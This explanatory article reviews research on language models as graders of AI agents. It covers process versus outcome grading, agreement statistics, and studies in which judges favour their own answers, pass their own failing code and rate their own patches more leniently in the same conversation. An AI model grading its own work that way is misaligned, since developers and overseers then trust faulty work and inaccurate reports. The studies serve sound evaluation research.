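# The reliability of language models as graders of AI agents' steps, and the case for verifiable outcomes

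## What it means to grade an agent's steps

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a database query or a payment function, and reading what they return. Agents now answer support requests, write and test code, and operate desktop software. A single task can take hundreds of steps, which are slow and expensive for a person to read, so researchers and developers often have another language model, called the judge, read and grade them. It matters how far these grades can be trusted, because they affect how agents rank on benchmarks and, in training, which behaviour a model learns.

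A judge reads all or part of a trajectory, the full record of one run. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) defines a trajectory as a goal, a series of steps and a final reply, where each step consists of the agent's thought, its tool call and the observation that comes back. Other papers call it a "transcript" or "trace".

### A refund without an eligibility check

Mohammadi's testbed simulates a support desk for an online shop. In one example, a customer asks for a refund. The written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount and reply. The agent does all of this except confirm eligibility. The payment tool does not check eligibility either, so the refund goes through. This design is deliberate, since a real payments interface would behave the same way.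 The customer was entitled to a full refund, so the amount is correct, and the reply is word for word what a faultless run would have produced.

A grader that reads only the request and the reply cannot distinguish this run from the faultless one, because both are the same in the two runs. A passing grade therefore doesn't show whether the agent did the check that is missing here.

A program that compares the final database with the expected one also passes the run. It is correct about the final database, because the order shows a refund of the right amount, and skipping the eligibility check changes no records, since the check only reads them.

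A grader that checks every step against the procedure has enough evidence to fail the run, because the record goes straight from the policy to the payment. Researchers plant such faults to measure whether graders actually use that evidence.

A silent fault is a wrong step that leaves the required end state intact. Whether a fault stays silent depends partly on luck. In the testbed, the same omission on an order with a restocking fee leads to a refund of the full price, which is more than the customer is due, and the run then fails the database comparison. An agent that never checks eligibility will also eventually pay someone whose refund window has closed. The right grade for the original run therefore depends on whether the goal is to check that this customer got the right amount or that the agent can safely use the payment tool unsupervised.

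*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines "outcome" as the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A judge that reads only the reply is relying on the agent's own account of the outcome.

### What the grade is about, and who gives it

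Arguments about judges often conflate what is graded with who or what grades it. A grade can assess how the agent worked (process grading) or the end result alone (an outcome check), and the grader can be a language model, a program or a person. These two choices are independent. Anthropic lists model-based, code-based and human graders and notes that each evaluates some portion of either the transcript or the outcome, which gives six combinations of grader and object.

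Programs that check outcomes are probably the most familiar of these. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) simulated a retail desk and an airline desk. They passed a conversation only if the final database was identical to the one correct result and the agent's messages contained the required information, such as the sum refunded. They conceded that passing might be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could break the shop's policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses the same method, which it calls final-state evaluation, and notes that it doesn't measure properties of the trajectory such as efficiency. τ-bench also supports checks on individual actions, but most of its tasks leave them out of the main reward.

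Programs can grade the process as well. ToolSandbox, another benchmark for tool-using agents, tests for intermediate milestones and forbidden events, according to the benchmark comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). The support desk has such a checker with eight rules, one of which flags any refund that wasn't preceded by a passing eligibility check.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal it aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This took 5 to 20 hours per task. A judge model then answered the same questions. The researchers wanted more detail than an end-state check provides, because such a check gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and to one that fails at the ninth. This kind of grading measures progress,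 not whether the agent followed the correct procedure. The refund run would count as making progress unless the eligibility check was listed as a subgoal.

People and models also grade outcomes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and vote for the better answer. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare pairs of answers in place of users.

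| | Model as grader | Program as grader | Person as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Process** | A judge labels each step of a desktop task against subgoals (Wang and colleagues) | ToolSandbox tests for milestones and forbidden events (*When Interfaces Speak*) | Annotators label the same desktop steps (Wang and colleagues) |
| **Outcome** | GPT-4 picks the better of two chat answers (Zheng and colleagues) | τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one (Yao and colleagues) | Chatbot Arena users vote for an answer (Zheng and colleagues) |

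In practice, developers mix these. Anthropic's guide sketches an evaluation of an agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer. A model grades the agent against a rubric, a list of separate criteria to mark as met or not met, one of which is whether the agent showed empathy. One program confirms that the refund went through, and another checks that the agent made the required tool calls, including an identity check and a refund of at most 100. The required calls don't include an eligibility check, and a program like this catches a skipped check only if its author required it.

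### False passes, false fails and Cohen's kappa

Any grader can err by accepting wrong work (a false pass) or rejecting correct work (a false fail). Anthropic reports what amounts to a false fail by a program. On a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the evaluation scored the run as a failure.

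The false pass rate is the share of wrong work that the grader accepts, and the false fail rate is the share of right work that it rejects, so the two rates have different denominators. Many papers call the false pass rate the false positive rate, but authors who count a detected fault as the positive case, such as Mohammadi, call a false fail a "false alarm".

Often nobody has a certain answer to compare with, only a second grader, and then researchers report how far the two agree. Raw percentages flatter graders when one verdict is much more common than the other. In their 2008 survey, Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a task where 95% of items belong to one category. Two people who hand out labels at random in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of the items. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

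κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the observed agreement, and Ae is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. In the survey's worked example, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
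|---|---|---|---|
| **B: statement** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **B: request** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 utterances, so the observed agreement Ao is 0.70. A chooses "statement" 30% of the time and B 40%, so by chance both would choose it with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and both would choose "request" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The agreement expected by chance, Ae, is therefore 0.54. Kappa is 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35, which means that 70% agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

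Correcting for chance agreement can change one's view of a judge. Mohammadi tested a small judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which flagged 297 of 300 faulty runs and all 100 clean ones. Its verdicts matched the correct labels 74% of the time, and its false pass rate was 1%. But its false fail rate was 100%, and its kappa was just below zero.

Kappa has weaknesses too. It combines both kinds of error into one figure, so two judges may have the same kappa even if one mostly accepts bad steps and the other mostly rejects good ones. Agreement also doesn't establish that the judges are correct. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers may share a prejudice "while still being objectively wrong", and two judges built on the same language model could easily do so.

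### Where the practice came from

Experiments comparing process and outcome in language models began with school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models at DeepMind on primary-school word problems. One model learned from final answers alone, another from full worked solutions. They got about the same share of answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%), but their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right answer, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model, against 11.4% for the other. The margins of error are wide because annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly answers that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its working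 says he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used harder problems and far more labels, with people grading 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They trained one reward model, a model that scores another model's work, on these step labels and a second on final answers only. Each reward model then picked the best of 100 candidate solutions to math and science exam questions that were newer than the models' original training data. The step-trained model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model. The two had learned from different sets of solutions, so the type of label may not account for the whole gap, but the step-trained model also did better in a smaller experiment with identical solutions. False passes explain part of the gap. An answer check accepts a solution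 that reaches the right number by bad reasoning, and the answer-trained model learned from those labels.

Lightman's team relied on people because they saw no simple way to automate step grading. There is now a simple way to do this in mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on outcomes alone. It scores 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding wrong steps in mathematical solutions, and beats a 72-billion-parameter model built for step grading.

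Language models came to be used as judges because an open-ended chat answer has no final number to check, and human votes are slow and expensive to collect. Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace human voters. It agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The researchers also found several weaknesses that others later studied. When two very similar answers were swapped, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. It gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor its own answers, and the researchers had too little data to say whether any of these differences reflected bias. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials,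 although it could solve basic problems of this sort when asked directly. When given a reference solution, it accepted a wrong answer in 3 of 20.

The 80% figure concerns preference, where the human vote is itself the standard. A step in a refund procedure is right or wrong whatever a voter prefers, so the mathematics trials are the closer precedent for judges of agents. But in mathematics a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong too, so grading the steps and grading the answer tend to give similar results. Uesato and colleagues expected the two to differ more in other domains.

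### The case for verifiable outcomes

The argument for replacing judges of steps with programs that check results has five premises:

1. Judges favour some authors, themselves in particular, beyond what the work deserves.
2. Judges often misgrade steps.
3. These errors distort benchmark scores and the training of agents.
4. Programs can check outcomes with less error.
5. The outcome captures what matters about the agent's work.

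The conclusion is that developers should grade agents by verifiable outcomes and not by a judge's opinion of their steps. Parts of the argument appear in the early papers. Lightman and colleagues wrote that a system which relies on a reward model is "only as reliable as the reward model itself", and premise 3 rests on the same idea. For premise 4, Yao and colleagues argued that when a task allows only one correct database, a simple comparison can replace "subjective and noisy human judgments". They were writing about human graders, but the same reasoning applies to models. Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome feedback where "a reliable and complete evaluation metric" exists. Premise 4 concerns the metric's reliability and premise 5 its completeness.

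The conclusion needs all five premises. If premise 1 is false, the errors may affect all agents equally and could leave their ranking unchanged. If premise 2 is false, favouritism is a problem for comparisons between models but no reason to give up step grades in general. If premise 3 is false, the errors would average out and do little harm. If premise 4 is false, the change replaces one faulty measure with another. If premise 5 is false, a program could measure the end state perfectly and still miss something the shop cares about, such as whether anyone checked that the customer was eligible.

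## Self-preference, and how to tell it from deserved preference

The first premise of the argument for verifiable outcomes is that judges are biased, above all towards themselves. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than the output's quality warrants, so a high rate of votes for itself is not enough to show it. If a model writes the better answer in 90% of comparisons, it should vote for itself 90% of the time, as an impartial judge would. The same rate would be a serious bias if the model deserved only half the votes. To measure self-preference, researchers need a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge, such as an answer key, a test suite, human labels or a panel of other models.

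### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split a judge's votes for itself into deserved and undeserved ones. A judge compares its own answers with those of a reference model, and an independent standard determines which answer is better. Four quantities describe the result:

- SP is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
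- Acc is the share of questions on which its answer really is the better one.
- ILSP, the illegitimate self-preference rate, is the average probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.
- LSP, the legitimate rate, is the same probability when its answer is better.

The bias is the difference between the votes the judge gives itself and the votes it deserves:

Bias = SP − Acc = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

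The first product is unearned credit, the share of comparisons in which the judge votes for its own worse answer. The second is unrecognised merit, the share in which it fails to vote for its own better answer. Suppose a judge's answers deserve to win 60% of comparisons (Acc = 0.6), and it votes for itself in 40% of the comparisons it should lose (ILSP = 0.4) and 80% of those it should win (LSP = 0.8). Unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The bias is only 0.04 because the two kinds of error mostly cancel. The judge votes for itself in 64% of comparisons, close to the 60% it should win, even though it gets 28% of comparisons wrong.

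For this reason Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on ILSP. But a high ILSP doesn't establish favouritism either. A judge that decided by tossing a coin would favour nobody, yet its ILSP and LSP would both be 0.5. For a model that deserves 30% of the votes, the formula would then give a bias of 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20, and for a model that deserves 70%, −0.20. To identify favouritism, one also has to know how the judge treats equally poor work by others.

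Early studies lacked this comparison. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models judge news summaries and found that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. Roytburg and colleagues point out that early tests of this kind could label a judge biased when its answers were in fact better.

### Rubrics that a program can check

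In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested for self-preference in judges that grade with a rubric. One might expect little bias there, because the judge doesn't have to choose between rival answers or interpret a scale. Twelve models, ranging from a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both produced the work and judged it.

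For each judge J and each model G, the overestimation rate O(J, G) is the share of the criteria failed by G's work that J nevertheless marks as met. This is the false pass rate, calculated separately for each author. The measure of self-preference is a ratio:

Ratio = O(J, J) / (average of O(J, G) over unrelated models G)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge passes its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family, since the judge may favour them too.

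IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and a program checks whether the text complies. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, most only slightly, and the researchers count only two as statistically significant. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but it had failed only 32 instructions and, as a judge, wrongly passed 7 of them, so its true ratio could easily be below 1.

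LiveCodeBench gave much clearer results. It consists of programming problems with hidden tests, and the judges had to say whether a piece of code would pass each of 5,685 tests.

| Judge | Share of all verdicts correct | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
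| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and also had by far the largest ratio. Both can be true because GPT-5's own code failed only 337 tests. GPT-5 wrongly marked 128 of those failures as passes, but these errors were only about 2% of its verdicts on its own code, so they barely lowered its overall accuracy.

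A ratio can also be large when both error rates are small. A judge that passes 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of everyone else's has a ratio of 20, but a difference of under two percentage points would rarely matter. GPT-5's ratio is large because its denominator is small, but its two rates also differ by 36 points, the widest gap of the twelve judges. A judge with a ratio close to 1 can still be a bad judge. Llama 4 Scout's ratio is close to 1 because it passes most failed tests, whoever wrote the code.

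HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has 48,562 criteria, many of them matters of opinion such as tone. No program can supply the correct verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large judges from different families. They then calculated how far each judge's score for a model differed from this reference, and subtracted the judge's average difference to remove general leniency. The smallest Gemma model gave itself almost 11 points too many out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5. Other judges marked themselves down, including the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, by about 2 points. The "up to 10 points" in the paper's summary therefore describes only the weakest judge. GPT-5's few extra points matter more in practice, because developers are more likely to use it as a judge and the best models often score close together. Those points may also understate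 its bias, because one of the five reference judges was another OpenAI model. Without that model in the reference, GPT-5's ratio on this benchmark rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

A majority vote of five judges cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from about 20 to about 4, and the ratio also fell significantly for three of the other four judges. None of the reductions on IFEval was significant. A vote can't remove errors that the judges share, and five large judges tended to pass the same failures. On criteria that all twelve models had failed, their verdicts agreed more often than chance would predict. Turning on reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also raised its ratio from about 1 to about 1.6.

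### When the judge could not answer the question itself

A judge's undeserved votes for its own answers occur, by definition, on questions it answered badly. Roytburg and colleagues object that a judge that couldn't answer a question is probably also unsure when grading answers to that question. It may then vote for a wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong, and it would do the same if another model had written that answer.

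Their control tests whether the judge prefers its own answers or is merely unsure which answer is better. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than the reference model's and measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. They then replace that answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measure the probability that the judge votes for the replacement. If the judge is merely unsure, the two probabilities should be about equal. Self-preference is the amount by which the first exceeds the second.

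The researchers reran four earlier experiments with this control, on tasks including mathematics, code, translation and news summaries. The judges were mostly open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, which are well behind today's models. The middle column below is derived from the two figures beside it.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference in points |
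|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, reading comprehension | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reading comprehension | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 2.5 7B look about equally biased without the control. With it, Llama 4 Scout slightly prefers its own wrong answers, while Qwen 2.5 7B slightly prefers other models' wrong answers.

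The last row concerns the kind of task that Panickssery and colleagues used, and it reverses their finding. The reversal is uncertain because GPT-4 may have preferred the substitutes for its own summaries because they were better. The substitutes came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and the control guarantees only that both summaries were worse than the reference, not that they were equally bad. The researchers have some evidence that the matching is fair across the whole set of experiments, since judges and their substitutes won similar shares of comparisons overall, with a correlation of 0.85.

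The paper describes its best-known figure, 89.6%, in two conflicting ways. The abstract reports that about half of the earlier findings remain statistically significant and that these cover 89.6% of total self-preference, which would mean that most of the bias is real. The introduction instead attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, which would mean that most of it isn't. The results support the introduction. Across the 50 combinations of judge and task outside the news summaries, the control reduces the judge's rate of voting for its own worse answers by an average of 89.6%. The conclusion matches this figure, since it puts the part that exceeds the control at 10.4%.

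The average reduction is rough because it gives Qwen 2.5 72B's 20 failed mathematics questions the same weight as Llama 3.1 8B's 2,341 failed reading questions. In some combinations the reduction exceeds 100% because the judge preferred the substitute, and these offset combinations in which a good deal of self-preference remained. The average therefore doesn't mean that every judge is nearly free of bias. On the MMLU questions, the remaining preference grew steadily with model size within the Qwen 2.5 family, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion.

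### What survives of the rubric findings

The objection applies to GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench, which compares GPT-5's failures with other models' failures, mostly on different tests. Strong models fail mainly where the code is hard to judge. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests involved code that the twelve judges graded with low average accuracy, compared with 19% for the smallest Gemma. Some of GPT-5's leniency towards itself could therefore come from the difficulty of judging that code.

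Pombal and colleagues checked whether difficult tests explained the effect by comparing GPT-5 with each of three other strong models, using only tests that both models had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 times as likely for gpt-oss-120B and 12 times for Qwen 3 235B. Each comparison used only 209 to 247 tests, so the estimates are imprecise, but even the lowest plausible ratio is about 3. On HealthBench, the same procedure gave ratios of 1.3 to 1.5. The headline figure of 20 therefore overstates self-preference, but test difficulty doesn't fully account for the effect. On IFEval, there was little effect to explain.

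Part of what remains may have nothing to do with favouritism. A model that misreads a specification writes code to match its misreading, and may misread the specification again when it grades that code. Another model's code may fail the same test because of a different mistake, which the judge can see. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only substitutes that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the working differed. Qwen 2.5 32B still favoured its own version by about 12 points, averaged over mathematics, code and exam questions, but for most of the smaller judges the difference was around zero or negative. Nobody has run this check on GPT-5's code verdicts. For a developer who relies on the grades, the cause matters less than the fact that GPT-5 overlooks its own faulty code far more often than other models' faulty code. The cause does matter when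 choosing a remedy, because hiding the author's name can't help a judge that repeats its own mistake.

### Whether stronger models are fairer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. Two further models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same request as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, seeing each pair in both orders. A vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times. The researchers took the rate of these votes and subtracted the rate at which the model consistently chose one particular answer from a pair written by two other models.

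Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. But the same Claude model was too lenient towards its own code on LiveCodeBench, so a judge's bias on one task does not reliably predict its bias on another.

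The quality of a model's answers didn't correlate with its bias. Of the thirteen models that could reliably pick the better of two answers when the gap was large, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were roughly neutral. The abstract's suggestion that more capable models are sometimes more biased holds for individual models, but these results don't establish a trend.

The method has two weaknesses. Two other language models decided which answers were equally good, although three human experts agreed with their classifications in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases. The baseline is a bigger problem, because it doesn't remove general preferences for a certain style as the researchers intended. It counts each pair of outside answers in both directions, so it always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style the judge prefers. A judge's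 preference for bullet points therefore still appears as self-preference if the judge also writes in them.

Two later studies suggest that the bias persists in newer judges and when people set the standard. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The answer's quality can't explain the gap, because all the judges ranked the same answer, but their medical opinions could. A model that prefers one treatment will recommend it and also rank that recommendation highly. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, uses human labels to measure how much more a judge prefers a related model's answers than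 people do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and model.

### Familiarity, recognition and labels

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for whatever self-preference is real. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) attributes it to familiarity: judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict, and a model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. The other explanation is self-recognition, a model's ability to identify its own text, which Panickssery and colleagues had linked to self-preference.

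Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine open models. To test familiarity, they compared each judge's own work only with other work that was about equally predictable to that judge. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48, so familiarity doesn't explain the result for code. The ratio was only 1.03 on HealthBench and slightly below 1 on IFEval. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written the work. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for work that the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for work that they didn't. This fits the recognition account but doesn't prove it, because the recognised programs may differ in other ways, such as length. Across all twelve judges, the ratio rose from 0.9 for a judge's shortest programs to 5.3 for its longest.

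Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without using model-written text. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then graded all the selections on a seven-point scale. The selections contained none of the models' own wording or formatting, but each model's tastes were recognisable enough that a simple statistical classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

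When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own a higher average score. Most of this was deserved, since other judges also liked the selections of the models that rated themselves highly. After the researchers corrected for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that barely told the selections apart, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. On every criterion, at least 81% of the ratings from those two judges fell on two neighbouring scores. Opposite biases may have cancelled out in the average, because the remaining judges still differed considerably from one another. Even so, the result counts against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference, since a model's own choices should have been the most familiar to it. It also suggests that the preferences in the medical rankings depend on something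 in the text, such as style or content.

In a second experiment, the judges saw each selection with a label attributing it either to themselves or to "another language model", and half the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, and the true author made no measurable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. With research proposals, the "own" label also raised overall scores, by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale, but it lowered the scores for feasibility.

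In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, naming the models reduced self-preference by about a tenth of a place. A judge can miss that a model's name is its own, whereas the label "your own selection" is unambiguous. An agent that grades its own work in the same conversation doesn't need a label, because its earlier actions already appear there as its own.

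## Bias when a judge grades an agent's actions

Most of the evidence on self-preference comes from finished answers, such as summaries, programs and medical advice. Agents raise a further problem because they often grade their own actions while still working. A coding agent may review its own patch (a proposed change to the code) before a developer merges it, or rate the safety of its next tool call. Developers often ask for the grade in the same conversation, which is simple and saves computation because the model can reuse work it has already done.

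### The same patch in two kinds of conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether grading in the same conversation changes the grade. They used SWE-bench, a set of real software issues from GitHub with test suites that show whether a patch works. They chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. A model wrote one patch for each issue and rated its correctness out of 10 in three settings:

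- In a fresh context, the patch appears in the user's message in a new conversation, as a proposal with no named author.
- In the same turn, the model writes the patch and rates it within a single response.
- In a later turn, the patch appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to give an action a better grade in the second and third settings than in the first.

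The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separate working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in a later turn. Given a random working patch and a random failing one, GPT-5 therefore rates the failing one higher about 1% of the time in a fresh context and 11% of the time in the same turn. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so an equal rise in all of them would not have changed it. It fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. A developer who accepts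 every patch above a fixed rating would therefore let through more faulty code.

Repeatedly misreading the task could account for some of the self-preference in code, but it can't explain why GPT-5 did worse at rating patches in its own conversation, because GPT-5 rated the same patches almost perfectly in a fresh context.

Khullar and colleagues found that telling the judge who wrote the patch had little effect, and that letting it reason longer didn't reliably reduce the bias. They tested ratings other than correctness, so the results are only indirect evidence about correctness grades. The first result also differs from that of Chae and colleagues, whose judges gave higher scores to story elements labelled as their own. Perhaps a label matters more when the judge has little else to base a grade on.

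### Why a test on other models' work can mislead

With self-attribution bias, unlike self-preference, a judge grades the same work differently depending on how it is presented, so differences in quality or style can't explain the bias. A judge can have either bias without the other. Moving a patch to a fresh context removes the cause of self-attribution bias, but the judge may still prefer its own code because of something in the code.

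The distinction also affects how developers should test a judge. They often use a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own earlier messages. A developer who saw only this result would conclude that the format does no harm. In use, the judge would grade patches it had written itself, and might do worse.

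Khullar and colleagues are inconsistent about which judge produced the lower figures. They name GPT-5, rating its own code, in a caption, but Claude Sonnet 4 in the main text. If the caption is right, comparing these figures with Claude's 0.99 mixes the effect of authorship with differences between the two judges. But the researchers also had each model rate patches by all the others, and ratings rose mainly when the judge had written the patch itself. This is better evidence that static tests overestimate judges that grade their own work.

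The experiments used single patches and short exchanges with models from 2025 or earlier. They did not include runs of hundreds of tool calls, where the judge's own earlier messages would make up much more of the conversation. The effect could be larger in such runs, or it could fade as the action gets further back in the conversation.

### Judges that favour their own model's agents

A developer can avoid self-attribution bias by having a judge read the work in a fresh context. The judge may still favour agents built on its own model, though the evidence is mixed.

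The clearest sign comes from customer complaints. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, had seven models handle complaints from simulated customers of airlines, hotels, restaurants and other businesses. Four of the models then graded the conversations from 1 to 5 on how fairly the agent had treated the customer, how well it had run the process and how suitable the remedy was. Because some judges are stricter than others, the researchers standardised each judge's scores, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then calculated, for each conversation:

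Advantage = the judge's standardised score − the average standardised score from the other three judges

The table gives the average advantage for the four agents whose models also served as judges.

| Judge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as agent | GPT-5 as agent | Llama 3.3 70B as agent | Qwen3-32B as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.15 | +0.13 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| GPT-5 | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
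| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.19 | −0.22 | +0.27 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.11 | +0.19 |

Each judge gave its largest advantage to its own model, and all four effects are statistically significant. The judges seem to favour the same model rather than the whole model family, although Ng and colleagues describe the bias as a family preference. GPT-5 scored GPT-4o about as the other judges did (+0.03) and GPT-4o mini lower than they did (−0.12).

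It is also unclear how much of GPT-5's +0.09 is favouritism. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure for GPT-5's agent was higher, at +0.13, and GPT-5's is positive largely because Llama gave that agent low scores. As with the medical rankings, a difference between judges over what counts as good service would also look like bias. The effects for Llama and Qwen are harder to dismiss, because each gave its own agent a much higher score than any other judge did.

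The favouritism barely changed the ranking of the agents, because the gaps between most agents were larger than the bias. All four judges placed GPT-5 first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro second and Qwen3-32B third by average score, and their rankings differed only in fifth and sixth place. These agents only talked to customers and made no tool calls, so the result may not carry over to judges that read a log of database queries.

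In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested whether judges favour work labelled with their own name. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each chose security measures to protect a computer network on a limited budget, and the same four models graded the plans on a six-point scale. They graded the plans first without names and then with the names swapped, so that ChatGPT's plan appeared under Claude's name, Claude's under Gemini's, and so on. For each judge, the researchers compared the score it gave the plan carrying its name with the score it gave the same plan unnamed.

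ChatGPT scored the plan with its name 0.33 points higher and Claude 0.11 higher, while Gemini scored the plan with its name 0.26 lower and Grok 0.19 lower. The average over all 108 comparisons was zero. This is evidence against a general preference for one's own name, but it can't rule out a preference for one's own plans, because no judge saw its own plan under its own name. Gemini and Grok, the two judges that marked down plans with their names, both scored their own plans slightly higher than the other models' plans in the anonymous round.

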